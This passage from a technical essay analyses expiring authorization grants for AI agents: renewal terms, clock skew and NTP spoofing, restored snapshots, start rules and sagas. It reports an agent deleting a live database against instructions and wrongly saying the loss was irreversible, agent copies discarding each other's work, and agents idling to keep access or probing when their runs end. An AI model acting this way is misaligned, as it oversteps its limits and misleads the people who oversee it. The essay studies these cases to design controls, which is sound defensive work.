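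The square root makes the best term change slowly. If the harm rose a hundredfold, to $20,000 an hour, T* would fall only tenfold, to half an hour. Few owners could confidently say how often a grant goes wrong or how much harm would follow. But if their estimate of λ or h is four times too high or too low, the term will be half or twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by just 25%.

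The rule has the same form as one that John Young published in 1974 for long computations. Saving work more often takes more time but reduces how much is lost when the computer fails. If saving takes δ hours and failures come every M hours on average, Young's best interval between saves is √(2δM). Replacing δ with c/h and M with 1/λ gives the rule for renewals. Gray and Cheriton's model of leases also weighs frequent renewals against long terms, but in messages rather than dollars.

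### Allowing for missed renewals

The calculation so far assumes that the owner never misses a renewal. Suppose instead that an owner who is present and wants the work to continue still misses 2% of renewals, and that each miss costs the company $1,000 in delay and restarting. Each renewal then has an expected cost of $20 from misses, plus $5 of the owner's time. This raises c to $25 and T* to about 11 hours.

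The next table applies these figures to an eleven-day task. A five-hour term needs 52 renewals, and the chance of making them all is 0.98⁵², or about 35%.

| Term | Cost per hour if the owner never misses | Cost per hour if the owner misses 2% | Chance of missing none in eleven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $2.90 | $12.90 | 7% |
| 5 hours | $2.00 | $6.00 | 35% |
| 11 hours | $2.65 | $4.47 | 63% |
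| 24 hours | $5.01 | $5.84 | 82% |
| 48 hours | $9.70 | $10.12 | 90% |

If the company asked a deputy whenever the owner didn't answer, and the deputy also missed 2% of requests, both would miss only one renewal in 2,500. The best term would then fall back to a little over five hours.

That calculation assumes the misses are independent, which is optimistic. An owner who is asleep or on a long flight misses every renewal that comes due, and a deputy in the same time zone is probably asleep too. In its guide *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare, which hosts agents, expects human approvals to take hours or days. If the owner may need a full day to answer, the request to renew a five-hour grant would have to go out 19 hours before the grant began. If a person must renew a grant, its term therefore can't usefully be much shorter than the time that person takes to reply.

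The model also assumes that the owner checks as carefully at the fiftieth renewal as at the first, which is doubtful.

### Harm that takes seconds

A more serious problem is that some harm happens almost instantly. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the coding platform Replit was building software for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. On day nine of an eleven-day project, despite repeated instructions to change nothing, the agent ran a command that erased a live database of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent reported that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds" and that nobody could undo the damage, but restoring the data worked.

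A shorter term would probably not have prevented this. The user was still working with the agent and would presumably have renewed its access that morning. In the model, if the whole loss D comes at the moment the grant goes wrong, the cost per hour is

c/T + λD

The term no longer affects the harm at all, so shortening it only adds renewals.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale when Jarred Sumner used dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate his program Bun into another programming language. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the copies began interfering with one another's work about two minutes after he started them on the full set of files. One ran a command that sets unfinished changes aside, and a command that discards them soon followed. Sumner told the copies to stop using such commands. Any grant long enough for a person to renew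 would have expired too late to prevent the interference.

A grant that expires before an irreversible act is due, such as the deletion on day eleven, can still prevent that act, but only if the agent keeps to the schedule.

An owner who can't estimate λ can plan for the worst case instead. If L is the largest loss the owner will accept, the term should be no longer than L/h. With a $2,000 limit, the term would be at most ten hours when harm runs at $200 an hour, and at most six minutes when it runs at $20,000 an hour. The rule allows for a grant that goes wrong immediately after renewal, so the term and any overrun window together must fit within L/h. If one command can erase a million-dollar database in ten seconds, harm runs at $100,000 a second, and the same $2,000 limit would require a term of a fiftieth of a second, which is too short to be useful.

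### Different rules for different actions

For actions like that, somebody has to approve the action itself. UT Austin's slides sort actions by how serious they are and whether anyone can reverse them. Applied to the migration, their five levels would look like this:

| Kind of action | Example from the migration | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Reading the old database | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
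| Local and reversible | Editing the agent's own copying script | Automatic, with a record of the changes and a clean-up |
| Shared and reversible | Creating a server that no customer uses yet | Notify people |
| External, with real consequences | Switching customers to the new system | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Deleting the old database | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency override |

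Under the slides' procedure, the agent first writes out exactly what it intends to do, including the target, the timing and the conditions that must hold. A person approves that exact text. The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks the conditions again, and if anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

The 15 minutes start when the owner approves the deletion, so the approval is just as fresh if the owner takes a day to answer. If the owner never answers, the deletion doesn't happen, because under the rules in the slides, being unavailable doesn't count as giving permission. Meanwhile, the copying can continue under its own, longer grant.

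The procedure could also account for the lawsuit. One of the conditions could be "No court has ordered us to keep these records," which the software would have to confirm with the legal department's system. But the owner would have to think of adding that condition. Otherwise, stopping the deletion would depend on the approver knowing about the lawsuit.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a system should authorize each action separately, rather than extend broad trust at the start. Software can do this thousands of times a day. A person can't, but could approve only the irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions that customers' agents took through its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. *TraceDance* (2026),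 which collected records of people using agents, found an average of 52.4 actions per session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, a user would have to approve, on average, fewer than one action in every two sessions.

Both figures warrant some caution. Claude itself classified the actions in Anthropic's sample, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether some of them were only simulated. Nearly half of the actions involved software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. An agent that handles someone's email would ask for approval much more often.

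A system can also narrow an agent's authority when the user is away, rather than end it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that began an overnight session on its own after its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Its policy allowed it to inspect things, write reports, build tools and do reversible maintenance on the user's computer, but not to make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes to the system. Under a similar rule, the migration agent would keep copying after the owner stopped responding, but would not change or delete the old database.

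Claude Code has a looser rule for one kind of unattended work. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user starts a repeating task without saying what it should do, Claude continues any unfinished work from the conversation. It takes irreversible steps, such as deleting something, only if they continue work already authorized in the conversation. This rule would not prevent the deletion of the old records, because the owner authorized it on day one.

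### A short interval and a maximum life

A single time limit rarely suits every way that support for an agent can end. If the controlling agent crashes, its subagents should stop within minutes, but asking the owner to renew a grant that often would be impractical. A grant can therefore have both a short term that software renews automatically and a maximum life, counted from the day the owner issued it, that automatic renewal cannot extend.

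The square-root rule explains why the two limits can be so far apart. Suppose the controlling agent crashes once in 500 hours, its subagents then do $200 of harm an hour, and an automatic renewal costs a hundredth of a cent. The best interval is about 80 seconds. With the same λ and h, it was 5 hours when a renewal cost $5 of a person's time.

Suppose the migration's permission service renews the agent's grant every ten minutes, for a maximum of two days:

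- If the controlling agent crashes, the subagents' authority ends within ten minutes.
- If the owner wants to stop the work, the service refuses the next renewal, and the authority again ends within ten minutes.
- If the owner disappears after renewing on day two, the authority ends on day four.

Only the maximum life needs the owner's attention, and over eleven days it needs it five times.

Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound has both limits, while Entra's access tokens have only the short one.

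A maximum life restrains the agent only if the agent can't obtain a new grant by itself. Repeating tasks in Claude Code expire seven days after the user creates them, however often they have run. Anthropic tells users who need a task to last longer to cancel and recreate it before it expires, or to use another kind of scheduling. Claude has tools for creating and deleting these tasks, so a user could presumably ask it on the first day to recreate one every week. That would defeat the limit much as the owner's renewal script did. Also, only the repeated instruction expires, so any password or key the agent was using would stay valid.

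### Periods in use

Terms that companies use or researchers propose range from seconds to a month:

| What expires | After how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat in Deochake's tests | 30 seconds | Subagents should stop soon after their parent does |
| An IETF transaction token | Normally minutes | Programs can't always detect a second use |
| UT Austin's approval for a single action | 15 minutes | Circumstances may change before the agent acts |
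| An ordinary Microsoft access token | 1 hour | A service may not hear of a revocation before the token expires |
| A Microsoft token for services that receive revocation notices | Up to 28 hours | Applications run more reliably, and notices can end access early |
| A repeating task in Claude Code | 7 days | Limits "how long a forgotten loop can run" |
| Cyber Daily's proposed authority lease | 30 days | People stop noticing an automated process that works |

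The periods up to 28 hours mostly suit machines, which can renew with almost no effort, or permissions that nobody needs to renew. The longer periods suit people. This is roughly what the square-root rule would predict, although the reasons given are all qualitative, with no numerical estimate of the harm.

Some of the expiry periods look rather arbitrary. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (2026) reported in March that Claude Code's repeating tasks expired after three days, so Anthropic has since more than doubled the period. Among similar products, Qoder's documentation gives seven days and WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks* gives three, though the danger from a forgotten task probably doesn't differ that much between them.

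### How long agents actually run

Most agents stop long before the longer terms would matter. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, was under 25 minutes in late September 2025. It rose to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell slightly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a 99.9th percentile of almost an hour among programmers who agreed to share their session records. Its data run to September 2026, but these programmers are early adopters, so the higher figure doesn't prove that stretches of work have become longer in ordinary use.

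A one-hour term would therefore cover nearly every stretch of this work. But it would add little control, because a person who gives an agent a new instruction every few minutes can already stop it at any time.

Some agent runs are exceptionally long. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex, its coding agent, built a design tool over about 25 hours without interruption. One-hour credentials would have needed 24 renewals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents ran for tens of hours, but only with help. Software restarted each agent's session every hour, because after a few hours the agents became less active and got stuck in idle loops. The model also often signalled that it had finished, and each time the software sent it a message asking it not to stop.

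Automatic messages are common. *TraceDance* found that users wrote 74.8% of the inputs to Claude Code but only 30.8% of the inputs to OpenClaw, and software generated the rest. If every input renewed the agent's grant, software would trigger more than two-thirds of OpenClaw's renewals.

People also run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, found that the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. If each agent had its own five-hour grant, the user would face about 14 renewals a day. A single grant covering all three would need about five renewals a day, but the user would then be deciding on three pieces of work at once.

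Outside OpenAI, such heavy use is still rare. In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users at other organizations never ran two agents at the same time. For now, the burden of renewal falls mainly on a small group of heavy users, but their use is growing quickly. Daily running time at OpenAI's 99th percentile had risen by nearly 88% since early April.

The time a task would take a person is a poor guide to how long an agent needs access. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May, 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Those estimates don't measure how long Codex ran.

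Agents can finish a task much sooner than a human team would. Sumner thought that a small team of engineers would need a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code. In May 2026, about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, did it in eleven days. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and he monitored the work for most of the eleven days. But if he had set the agents' end date by his estimate for a human team, they could have kept their access for more than eleven months after finishing.

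## Whose clock decides that a grant has expired

The owner's grant in the migration expires at the end of day four, but the clocks on different machines reach that moment at slightly different times. The permission service set the end time by its own clock when it issued the grant. The agent can check its machine's clock before it sends a request. The old database and the cloud provider each compare their own clock with the end time when a request arrives.

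The resource has to check expiry against its own clock, because the action happens there and most resources don't contact the issuer about every request. Gray and Cheriton could let leaseholders use their own clocks because V's workstations were cooperative. But an agent with administrator access to its machine can set that machine's clock to any time, and so can anyone who takes over the agent. If the old database relied on the agent's clock, a two-day grant could last indefinitely.

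An agent may also control a resource's clock without anyone intending it. The migration agent creates servers and installs software on them. If the new database runs on one of those servers and checks grants by that server's clock, the agent could turn the clock back. The cloud provider's permission system, which the agent can't alter, should check the grants instead.

### Slow clocks and fast clocks

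Suppose the issuer creates a 300-second token at 12:00:00, with a stated expiry time of 12:05:00. If the resource's clock is 120 seconds behind the issuer's, it reaches 12:05:00 when the issuer's clock shows 12:07:00, so the token lasts 420 seconds. If the resource's clock is 120 seconds ahead, the token lasts only 180 seconds. Only the difference between the two clocks matters, so if both are 120 seconds slow, the token still lasts the intended 300 seconds.

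A fast clock makes a resource refuse good tokens. Many software libraries for checking tokens therefore allow some leeway, a short period after the stated end when the resource still accepts the token. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, a common format, permits a small leeway, usually of no more than a few minutes. If T is the term, s is how far the resource's clock is behind the issuer's (negative if it is ahead), and g is the leeway, the token lasts

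T + s + g

For a 300-second token, this gives:

| Resource's clock | No leeway | 60-second leeway | 5-minute leeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds slow | 420 seconds | 480 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Correct | 300 seconds | 360 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 120 seconds fast | 180 seconds | 240 seconds | 480 seconds |

The leeway keeps a resource with a fast clock from rejecting tokens too early, but it also extends tokens at a resource with a slow clock, where they already last too long. Even when every clock is right, a five-minute leeway doubles the life of this five-minute token. Clock errors mainly limit how short a term can usefully be. A two-minute error hardly matters for the owner's two-day grant, because it is less than a tenth of one percent of the term.

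Deochake measured the effect of a slow clock using heartbeats sent every 10 seconds with a maximum age of 30 seconds. After the parent agent died, its subagents kept their access for 40 seconds at a service with an accurate clock and for 70 seconds at one whose clock was 30 seconds slow.

The slow service would also refuse a subagent that sent its newest heartbeat while the parent was still signing new ones. Deochake's software refuses heartbeats that appear to come from the future, and at this service every new heartbeat appears to come from 30 seconds ahead. Once the parent died, the service's clock would catch up with the last heartbeat, and the service would accept it for 40 seconds. A subagent could avoid the early refusals by keeping older heartbeats and sending those.

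A service whose clock is behind accepts credentials after they should have expired. Deochake is somewhat reassured that corrections usually move clocks forward, which shortens credentials rather than extending them, but a forward correction means the clock was behind until then.

### How machines get the time

A computer keeps time by counting the vibrations of a quartz crystal. Deochake gives a typical error of 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, a clock would take about 70 days to drift by two minutes. An error that large usually means the machine stopped correcting its clock long ago, or somebody set the clock wrongly or tampered with it.

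Most machines correct their clocks with the *Network Time Protocol* (NTP), which Deochake says keeps them within 100 milliseconds. The machine asks a time server for the time and allows for the journey. Suppose it sends a request at 0.000 seconds by its own clock. The server receives the request at 2.050 seconds by the server's clock and replies at 2.051, and the reply arrives at 0.101 by the machine's clock. The machine averages the apparent differences on the two journeys:

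((2.050 − 0.000) + (2.051 − 0.101)) / 2 = 2.000

The machine calculates that its clock is two seconds slow. The calculation is correct only if the request and the reply take equally long to arrive. If somebody delayed the reply by one second, the machine would calculate 1.5 seconds instead and leave its clock half a second slow.

More seriously, the machine usually can't tell who sent the reply. NTP dates from 1985, and *An effort to secure the Network Time Protocol* (Jackson, 2026) describes it as still stubbornly unsecured. *Revisiting time* (Huston, 2026) warns that an attacker can pose as a time server or alter its messages. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra et al., 2016) showed that attackers who intercept this traffic can quickly shift a machine's clock, and that attackers elsewhere on the network sometimes can too.

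In the migration, a thief might have a copy of the agent's credential that expired at the end of day four. If the thief could turn the old database's clock back to day three, the credential would work again. Turning the clock forward would lock out an agent whose grant was still valid.

*Network Time Security* (NTS), which the IETF standardized as RFC 8915, lets a machine check that a reply came from the right server and that nobody changed it on the way. In *Securing time with NTS*, Nijveld reports very little adoption and says NTS still needs a good source of time that anyone can use by default. Nijveld's organization makes NTS software, so it has an interest in wider use, but Jackson also says the standard has been largely ignored so far.

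NTS has two gaps even where machines use it. Ladd and Dansarie (2026) point out in *Roughtime* that it gives no way to check whether the server is behaving correctly. A machine also needs to know roughly what time it is before it can connect securely, because the certificates that identify servers expire.

*Roughtime* is an experimental protocol meant to fill both gaps. A machine starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys, and then:

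1. It sends a random number to the first server.
2. The server replies with the time, a margin of error and a signature that covers the random number. The signature proves that the server produced the reply after receiving the request.
3. The machine makes a second request that depends on the first reply, and sends it to another server.
4. If the second server's time is too early to have followed the first reply, the signed messages prove that at least one of the servers is wrong.

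For example, if the first server gives the time as 12:00:00 and the second gives 11:40:00, each with a margin of three seconds, they can't both be right. The machine can report the contradiction, but it needs more replies to identify which server to distrust. Roughtime's design doesn't specify who would review such reports and remove bad servers from the list.

The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental standard. On 21 July, it was still with the editor who prepares standards for publication, according to that day's meeting minutes (IETF, 2026).

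### Clocks that state their own error

Roughtime's margin of error is useful for deciding whether a grant has expired. Google's TrueTime, a time service built for the company's Spanner database, also reports a margin of error, but a much smaller one. It gives a program the earliest and latest that the current time could be. GPS receivers and atomic clocks in Google's data centres usually keep those two times within a few milliseconds of each other.

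Suppose a grant ends at time E, and the resource's clock reads t but may be wrong by up to u in either direction. Under a strict rule, the resource accepts a request only if t + u is earlier than E. It never accepts a late request, but it may end the grant up to 2u too soon. Under a lenient rule, the resource accepts requests until t − u reaches E. This never cuts the grant short, but it may extend it by up to 2u.

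The resource can choose the rule according to the action. If the cloud provider's clock reads 11:59:58 PM on day four, accurate to within three seconds, the grant may or may not have ended. The provider could accept another batch of copied records but refuse to switch customers over. Before handing the job to a second agent, a permission service could wait until the earliest possible time is past the end of the first agent's grant.

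The margin should grow when a machine loses its time source. After ten days without corrections, a quartz clock with Deochake's typical error could be wrong by 17 seconds. A fixed leeway is the same whether the machine last corrected its clock a minute ago or a year ago.

### Doing without the time of day

A resource that can't trust its clock to show the right time may still trust it to measure an interval. It can then combine a timer with a random number:

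1. The old database sends the permission service a random number and starts a timer.
2. The permission service signs a reply that contains the number and confirms the agent's grant for 300 seconds.
3. The database checks the signature and the number, and accepts the agent's requests until the timer reaches 300 seconds.

The permission service can't have signed the reply before the number existed, so the confirmation can't be older than the timer shows. An attacker who delays the reply only shortens the time the agent has left. A quartz timer with Deochake's typical error would be wrong by 6 milliseconds after 300 seconds, and changing the time of day wouldn't affect it. But the agent loses access if the database can't reach the permission service.

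The random number in Deochake's protocol doesn't remove the need for a clock, because it shows only that the subagent is answering now, not that its parent is still running. For machines cut off from any time source, Deochake suggests numbering the heartbeats. The service stores the last number it accepted, n, and accepts a new heartbeat only if its number is from n + 1 to n + k. Deochake calculates that with k = 3 and a heartbeat every ten seconds, subagents lose access within 30 seconds of the parent stopping, if messages arrive in order.

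That limit seems to require more than messages arriving in order. Suppose the service has accepted heartbeat 9, the parent signs heartbeat 10 and dies, and the subagent keeps heartbeat 10 without using it. On day forty, 10 is still the next number, so the service accepts it. The rule limits how many more heartbeats the subagent can use, but not when it uses them. The rule can also shut out a subagent that is working properly. If the subagent makes no requests for 40 seconds, its newest heartbeat will be four ahead of the last one accepted, and the service will refuse it unless the subagent has kept one of those in between. Deochake tested the basic rule but left a full analysis of combining it with a clock to future work.

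Secure hardware can protect a counter or a key from the rest of the machine. A security chip, for example, can keep a counter that only goes up, which lets software detect that somebody has restored an older copy of its records. But whoever controls the machine can still switch it off or delay its messages, so the protected part may have no reliable measure of how much time has passed outside. Deochake notes that such hardware can prove what software it loaded, but the proof applies to one moment and doesn't show that anyone still authorizes that software to run. Deochake's analysis doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware.

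### An agent restored from an old copy

Even a perfect clock can't show that a grant was replaced before its end date. Engineers often save a complete copy of a running machine, called a *snapshot*, to restore after a failure. Suppose someone takes a snapshot of the migration agent's machine on the evening of day two, just after the owner renews the agent's grant. On day three, the owner, who is still answering messages, learns that one table contains medical records and replaces the grant with one that excludes that table. The machine fails on day four, and an engineer restores the snapshot. The agent now has the old grant again, which will pass any check of its end date until midnight.

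The restored agent's memory is out of date too. It may have a record of spending $2,000 of a $10,000 budget when it has spent $9,000. If only the agent keeps the count, it could spend another $8,000.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address a similar problem for agents that rewrite their own software and sometimes go back to an earlier version. They treat each version as a new *generation* with a number that can't be reused. An agent that returns to an old version becomes a new generation, even if the software is byte-for-byte identical, and needs new authorization. It doesn't get back revoked permissions or money that earlier generations spent.

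Zhu and Wang's ledger, which is outside the agent's control, keeps these records. When one generation replaces another, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so that a crash can't leave both able to act. The ledger also divides authority between copies. If an agent with 100 units to spend makes two successors, the ledger would divide whatever remains of the 100 between them. If each successor received the original limit instead, they could spend 200 in total.

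The same rule could cover a restored snapshot, but somebody would have to record the restoration in the ledger. Otherwise the restored machine would look like the agent it was copied from. The ledger would still show the $9,000 the agent had spent, and it would reject a generation it had already retired. But it might not detect that the original machine was running again and that two copies of the agent were now using the same grant.

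Zhu and Wang's test software made the right decision in all 64 trials, which covered 32 cases, each tested with two ways of connecting the agent to the ledger. Their proofs assume that every protected action passes through a checkpoint and that the ledger never loses its latest records. Restoring the ledger itself from a backup would break the second assumption, because spent money and retired generations could reappear as available. A resource that stores fencing tokens or used transaction numbers has the same weakness. After it is restored, it should refuse requests until it has obtained current records from another source.

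### Whether an agent knows how much time it has left

An agent shouldn't decide when its own grant expires, but it needs to know roughly when that will happen. For example, it shouldn't start switching customers over if the switch takes twenty minutes and the grant has only ten left.

Language models are poor at judging elapsed time without help. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 tasks, then timed them. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models had no significant relationship to the actual times. In a further test with tools, GPT-4o reported taking 30 seconds on tasks that had lasted ten minutes. Garikaparthi attributes these errors to models receiving text without direct access to elapsed time, and to the time needed to produce the same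 text varying with the hardware. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), however, found that models have some awareness of passing time, though it varies with their size and reasoning ability.

Telling a model the deadline once may not be enough. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents with no access to a clock negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When the agents knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When each message also stated the time remaining, they reached one in 32%. Nearly all the negotiations succeeded when the limit was on the number of turns instead of the time, so the agents were able to agree.

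Current agents usually do have a clock, but those tested in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) read the time from their records rather than sensing it. *AgentTime* tested three agents on 222 tasks, with a timer that the agents could neither see nor change. After each of 23 of these tasks, the researchers asked the agent how long it had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically wrong by only 7% when its records included timestamps and other clues. Without these clues, its typical error grew to a factor of 5.4, mostly because of short questions, and the other two agents were wrong by a factor of about 2.6.

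A permission service should therefore state the time remaining in every reply it sends the agent. Plain timestamps may not be enough. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell when information was old enough to need checking again in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. Even with a timestamp on each message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with human judges, where guessing would score 50%. The wording may also matter, since Sehgal and colleagues found that a message expressing urgency sometimes worked better than a countdown.

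The message should also make clear that the grant's end is a limit, not an amount of time to fill. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set period, and GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose records they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited. An agent that did this with a two-day grant would keep its access to the customer records without needing it. They also mention a report of agents trying to find out when their runs would end, which is another reason to keep the clock that decides expiry out of an agent's reach.

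An agent can know how much time is left and still not know whether its next step will fit. In the same tests, the agents' forecasts of their own working time were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, even though Astra kept close to a time somebody else had set. Most of the forecasts were too high, so an agent that relied on them would more often stop early than run out of time. But some were too low, and that is the error to guard against in the switch of customers. With a threefold margin, an agent with an hour left would begin the switch only if it expected to need 20 minutes or less. The same margin would mostly waste time when copying records, because the agent can usually stop after any batch.

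## When authority ends in the middle of a task

The migration agent can stop after any batch of copied records without doing much harm, but many tasks have worse places to stop. Suppose an online shop's agent processes orders under a grant that ends at 3:00 PM unless the shop's owner renews it. Shortly before three, a customer orders an $80 lamp. The agent has to reserve a lamp in the warehouse's system, charge the customer's card through a payment company and order a shipment from a courier. The owner doesn't renew the grant, and it lapses just after the agent charges the card, so the customer has paid for a lamp that the agent can no longer send.

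Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, object to counting this kind of halt as a success. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment. The letting agency's agent then demands the applicant's full bank history and biometric ID, and security software stops the application. This protects the applicant's data, but the deposit is lost. A person could have negotiated with the agency or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy.

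### What expiry can leave behind

The state of the lamp order depends on exactly when the grant ends:

| When the grant ends | The lamp | The customer's $80 | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | On sale | Not charged | Nothing |
| After the reservation | On hold | Not charged | Release the lamp |
| After the agent sends the charge, before a reply | On hold | Unknown | Find out whether the charge went through |
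| After the charge | On hold | Charged | Ship the lamp or refund the money |
| While the shipping request is on its way | On hold | Charged | Find out whether the courier accepted the request |
| After the courier accepts, before its reply arrives | Due to ship | Charged | Correct the shop's records |

The agent can't distinguish the last two cases, because in both it has sent a request and heard nothing.

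Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish services that check authority when they accept a request from services that check when the action takes effect. If the agent sends the shipping request at 2:59:59 and it arrives at 3:00:01, a courier that checks the grant on arrival refuses it. If the request arrives at 2:59:59 but the courier doesn't book the shipment until 3:00:05, the shipment goes ahead, like the migration agent's scheduled deletion, unless the courier checks again then. The shop can't recall an accepted request unless the courier offers a way to cancel it.

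Asking the courier may not settle the matter either. The courier might correctly report at 3:00:02 that it has no shipment for this order, then book one at 3:00:05. If someone at the shop took the report as a refusal and ordered another shipment, the customer could get two lamps.

### Atomic steps and the start rule

Expiry can't leave a step half done if the step is *atomic*, meaning it happens completely or not at all. The payment company's database can make the charge atomic, so that the customer never pays only $40 of the $80. Making the whole order atomic would be much harder, because the warehouse, the payment company and the courier would all have to keep the relevant records locked until all three were ready, and other customers' orders would have to wait.

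The agent can instead avoid starting work that it can't finish. Under a simple *start rule*, it begins a step only if

R > d + u

R is the time left in the grant by the agent's clock, d is the longest the step can take, and u is the furthest the resource's clock may be ahead of the agent's. Suppose a reservation takes up to 5 seconds, a charge up to 30 and a shipping request up to 20, and the resource's clock may be up to 2 seconds ahead. If the agent has 45 seconds left after reserving the lamp, it may start the charge, for which d + u is 32 seconds. The charge takes 25 seconds, leaving 20. The shipping request needs 22, so the agent has to stop. It has charged the customer without shipping the lamp, even though it followed the rule at every step.

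The rule should therefore cover everything from the charge to the next safe stopping point. Charging and shipping together need 30 + 20 + 2 = 52 seconds. If the courier turns the order down, the agent would also have to refund the money, which might take 30 seconds, and release the lamp, which might take 5. To be safe, it should have 87 seconds left when it starts the charge. With 45 seconds left, it should release the lamp and leave the order for later.

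This margin uses up 14.5% of a ten-minute grant but only 2.4% of a one-hour grant, which is another reason not to make terms too short.

The figures for d should come from records of past requests, since agents are bad at predicting how long their own work will take. Even good records can't establish a true maximum, and a delay like the 90 seconds at GitHub would overrun the whole margin. The start rule also depends on knowing when the grant will end, so it can't protect an order from a sudden revocation. In this respect, an end date disrupts unfinished work less than a stop order does.

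### Renewing early

An agent is less likely to lose its authority in the middle of a task if it asks for renewal well before that authority expires. DHCP, the protocol that lends network addresses to computers and phones, works this way. Halfway through the term, a device by default asks the server that issued its address for an extension. If it still has no answer after seven-eighths of the term, it asks any server that can help.

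With a 24-hour grant, the shop's agent could ask the owner for renewal after 12 hours and a deputy after 21. If the owner refused at hour 12, the agent would have 12 hours left to finish or cancel its open orders. Silence is less useful than a refusal, because the agent doesn't know until the grant expires whether an answer will come.

The shop also has to decide when the new term starts. If it starts at renewal, as in DHCP, a renewal at hour 12 lasts until hour 36, and the owner has to renew every 12 hours instead of every 24. If it starts when the old term ends, the owner can renew every 24 hours, but an owner who disappears just after renewing at hour 12 leaves the agent with authority until hour 48. The agent can then keep acting for up to 36 hours after its owner disappears, instead of 24.

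### Sagas

Some grants will still end at a bad moment, and the shop then needs a way to finish or undo the order. Database researchers worked out a method in the 1980s for long jobs that a crash might interrupt. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, noted that a job treated as one atomic unit may lock the records it uses for hours or days. They proposed dividing it into a *saga*, a series of short transactions that release their locks as they go. Each transaction T has a *compensating action* C that offsets its effect. If the saga has n transactions, the system guarantees that it will carry out either all of them,

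T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or some of them followed by their compensating actions in reverse order,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the lamp order, T₁ is the reservation, T₂ the charge and T₃ the shipment. If the order stops after the charge, the shop runs C₂ to refund the money and then C₁ to release the lamp. The shop could instead run T₃, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery. This requires a *save-point*, a stored record of how far the job has got.

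Compensating for a step means reversing the agent's own change, not restoring the old records. Suppose the warehouse had 12 lamps, the agent reserved one, and another customer then bought one, leaving 10. The compensating action adds one to the count, making it 11. Restoring the original 12 would offer for sale a lamp the shop didn't have. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the same danger in tests with files. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the changes kept both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve.

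Compensating actions can also leave traces:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a lamp | Release it | Another customer saw "out of stock" and left |
| Charge $80 | Refund $80 | Two entries on the card statement, and perhaps a fee |
| Order the shipment | Cancel it, or ask for the lamp back | The cost of postage |
| Email a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read the confirmation |

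Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken one and stopping payment on a mistaken cheque, but they admit that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile. Butler, a computer scientist, gives the example of a bookstore that discovers it has sold an out-of-print book. The store offers a refund and apologizes, but this doesn't restore the situation before the sale.

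Many actions available to agents seem impossible to fully undo. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 333 in the mildest class and 115 in the most severe, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were more severe for 67 of the other 73.

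To reduce the damage, the shop should send the confirmation email last, after the courier has accepted the shipment. It can also choose steps that lapse on their own. With many card payments, the shop can place a hold on the $80 and collect it later. If it never collects the money, the hold eventually ends and no refund is needed. The warehouse could likewise release any reserved lamp that hasn't shipped within an hour. If the agent collected the money only when the courier was ready to take the lamp, an expired grant would rarely leave the customer charged for a lamp that hadn't shipped.

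### Authority to finish or undo

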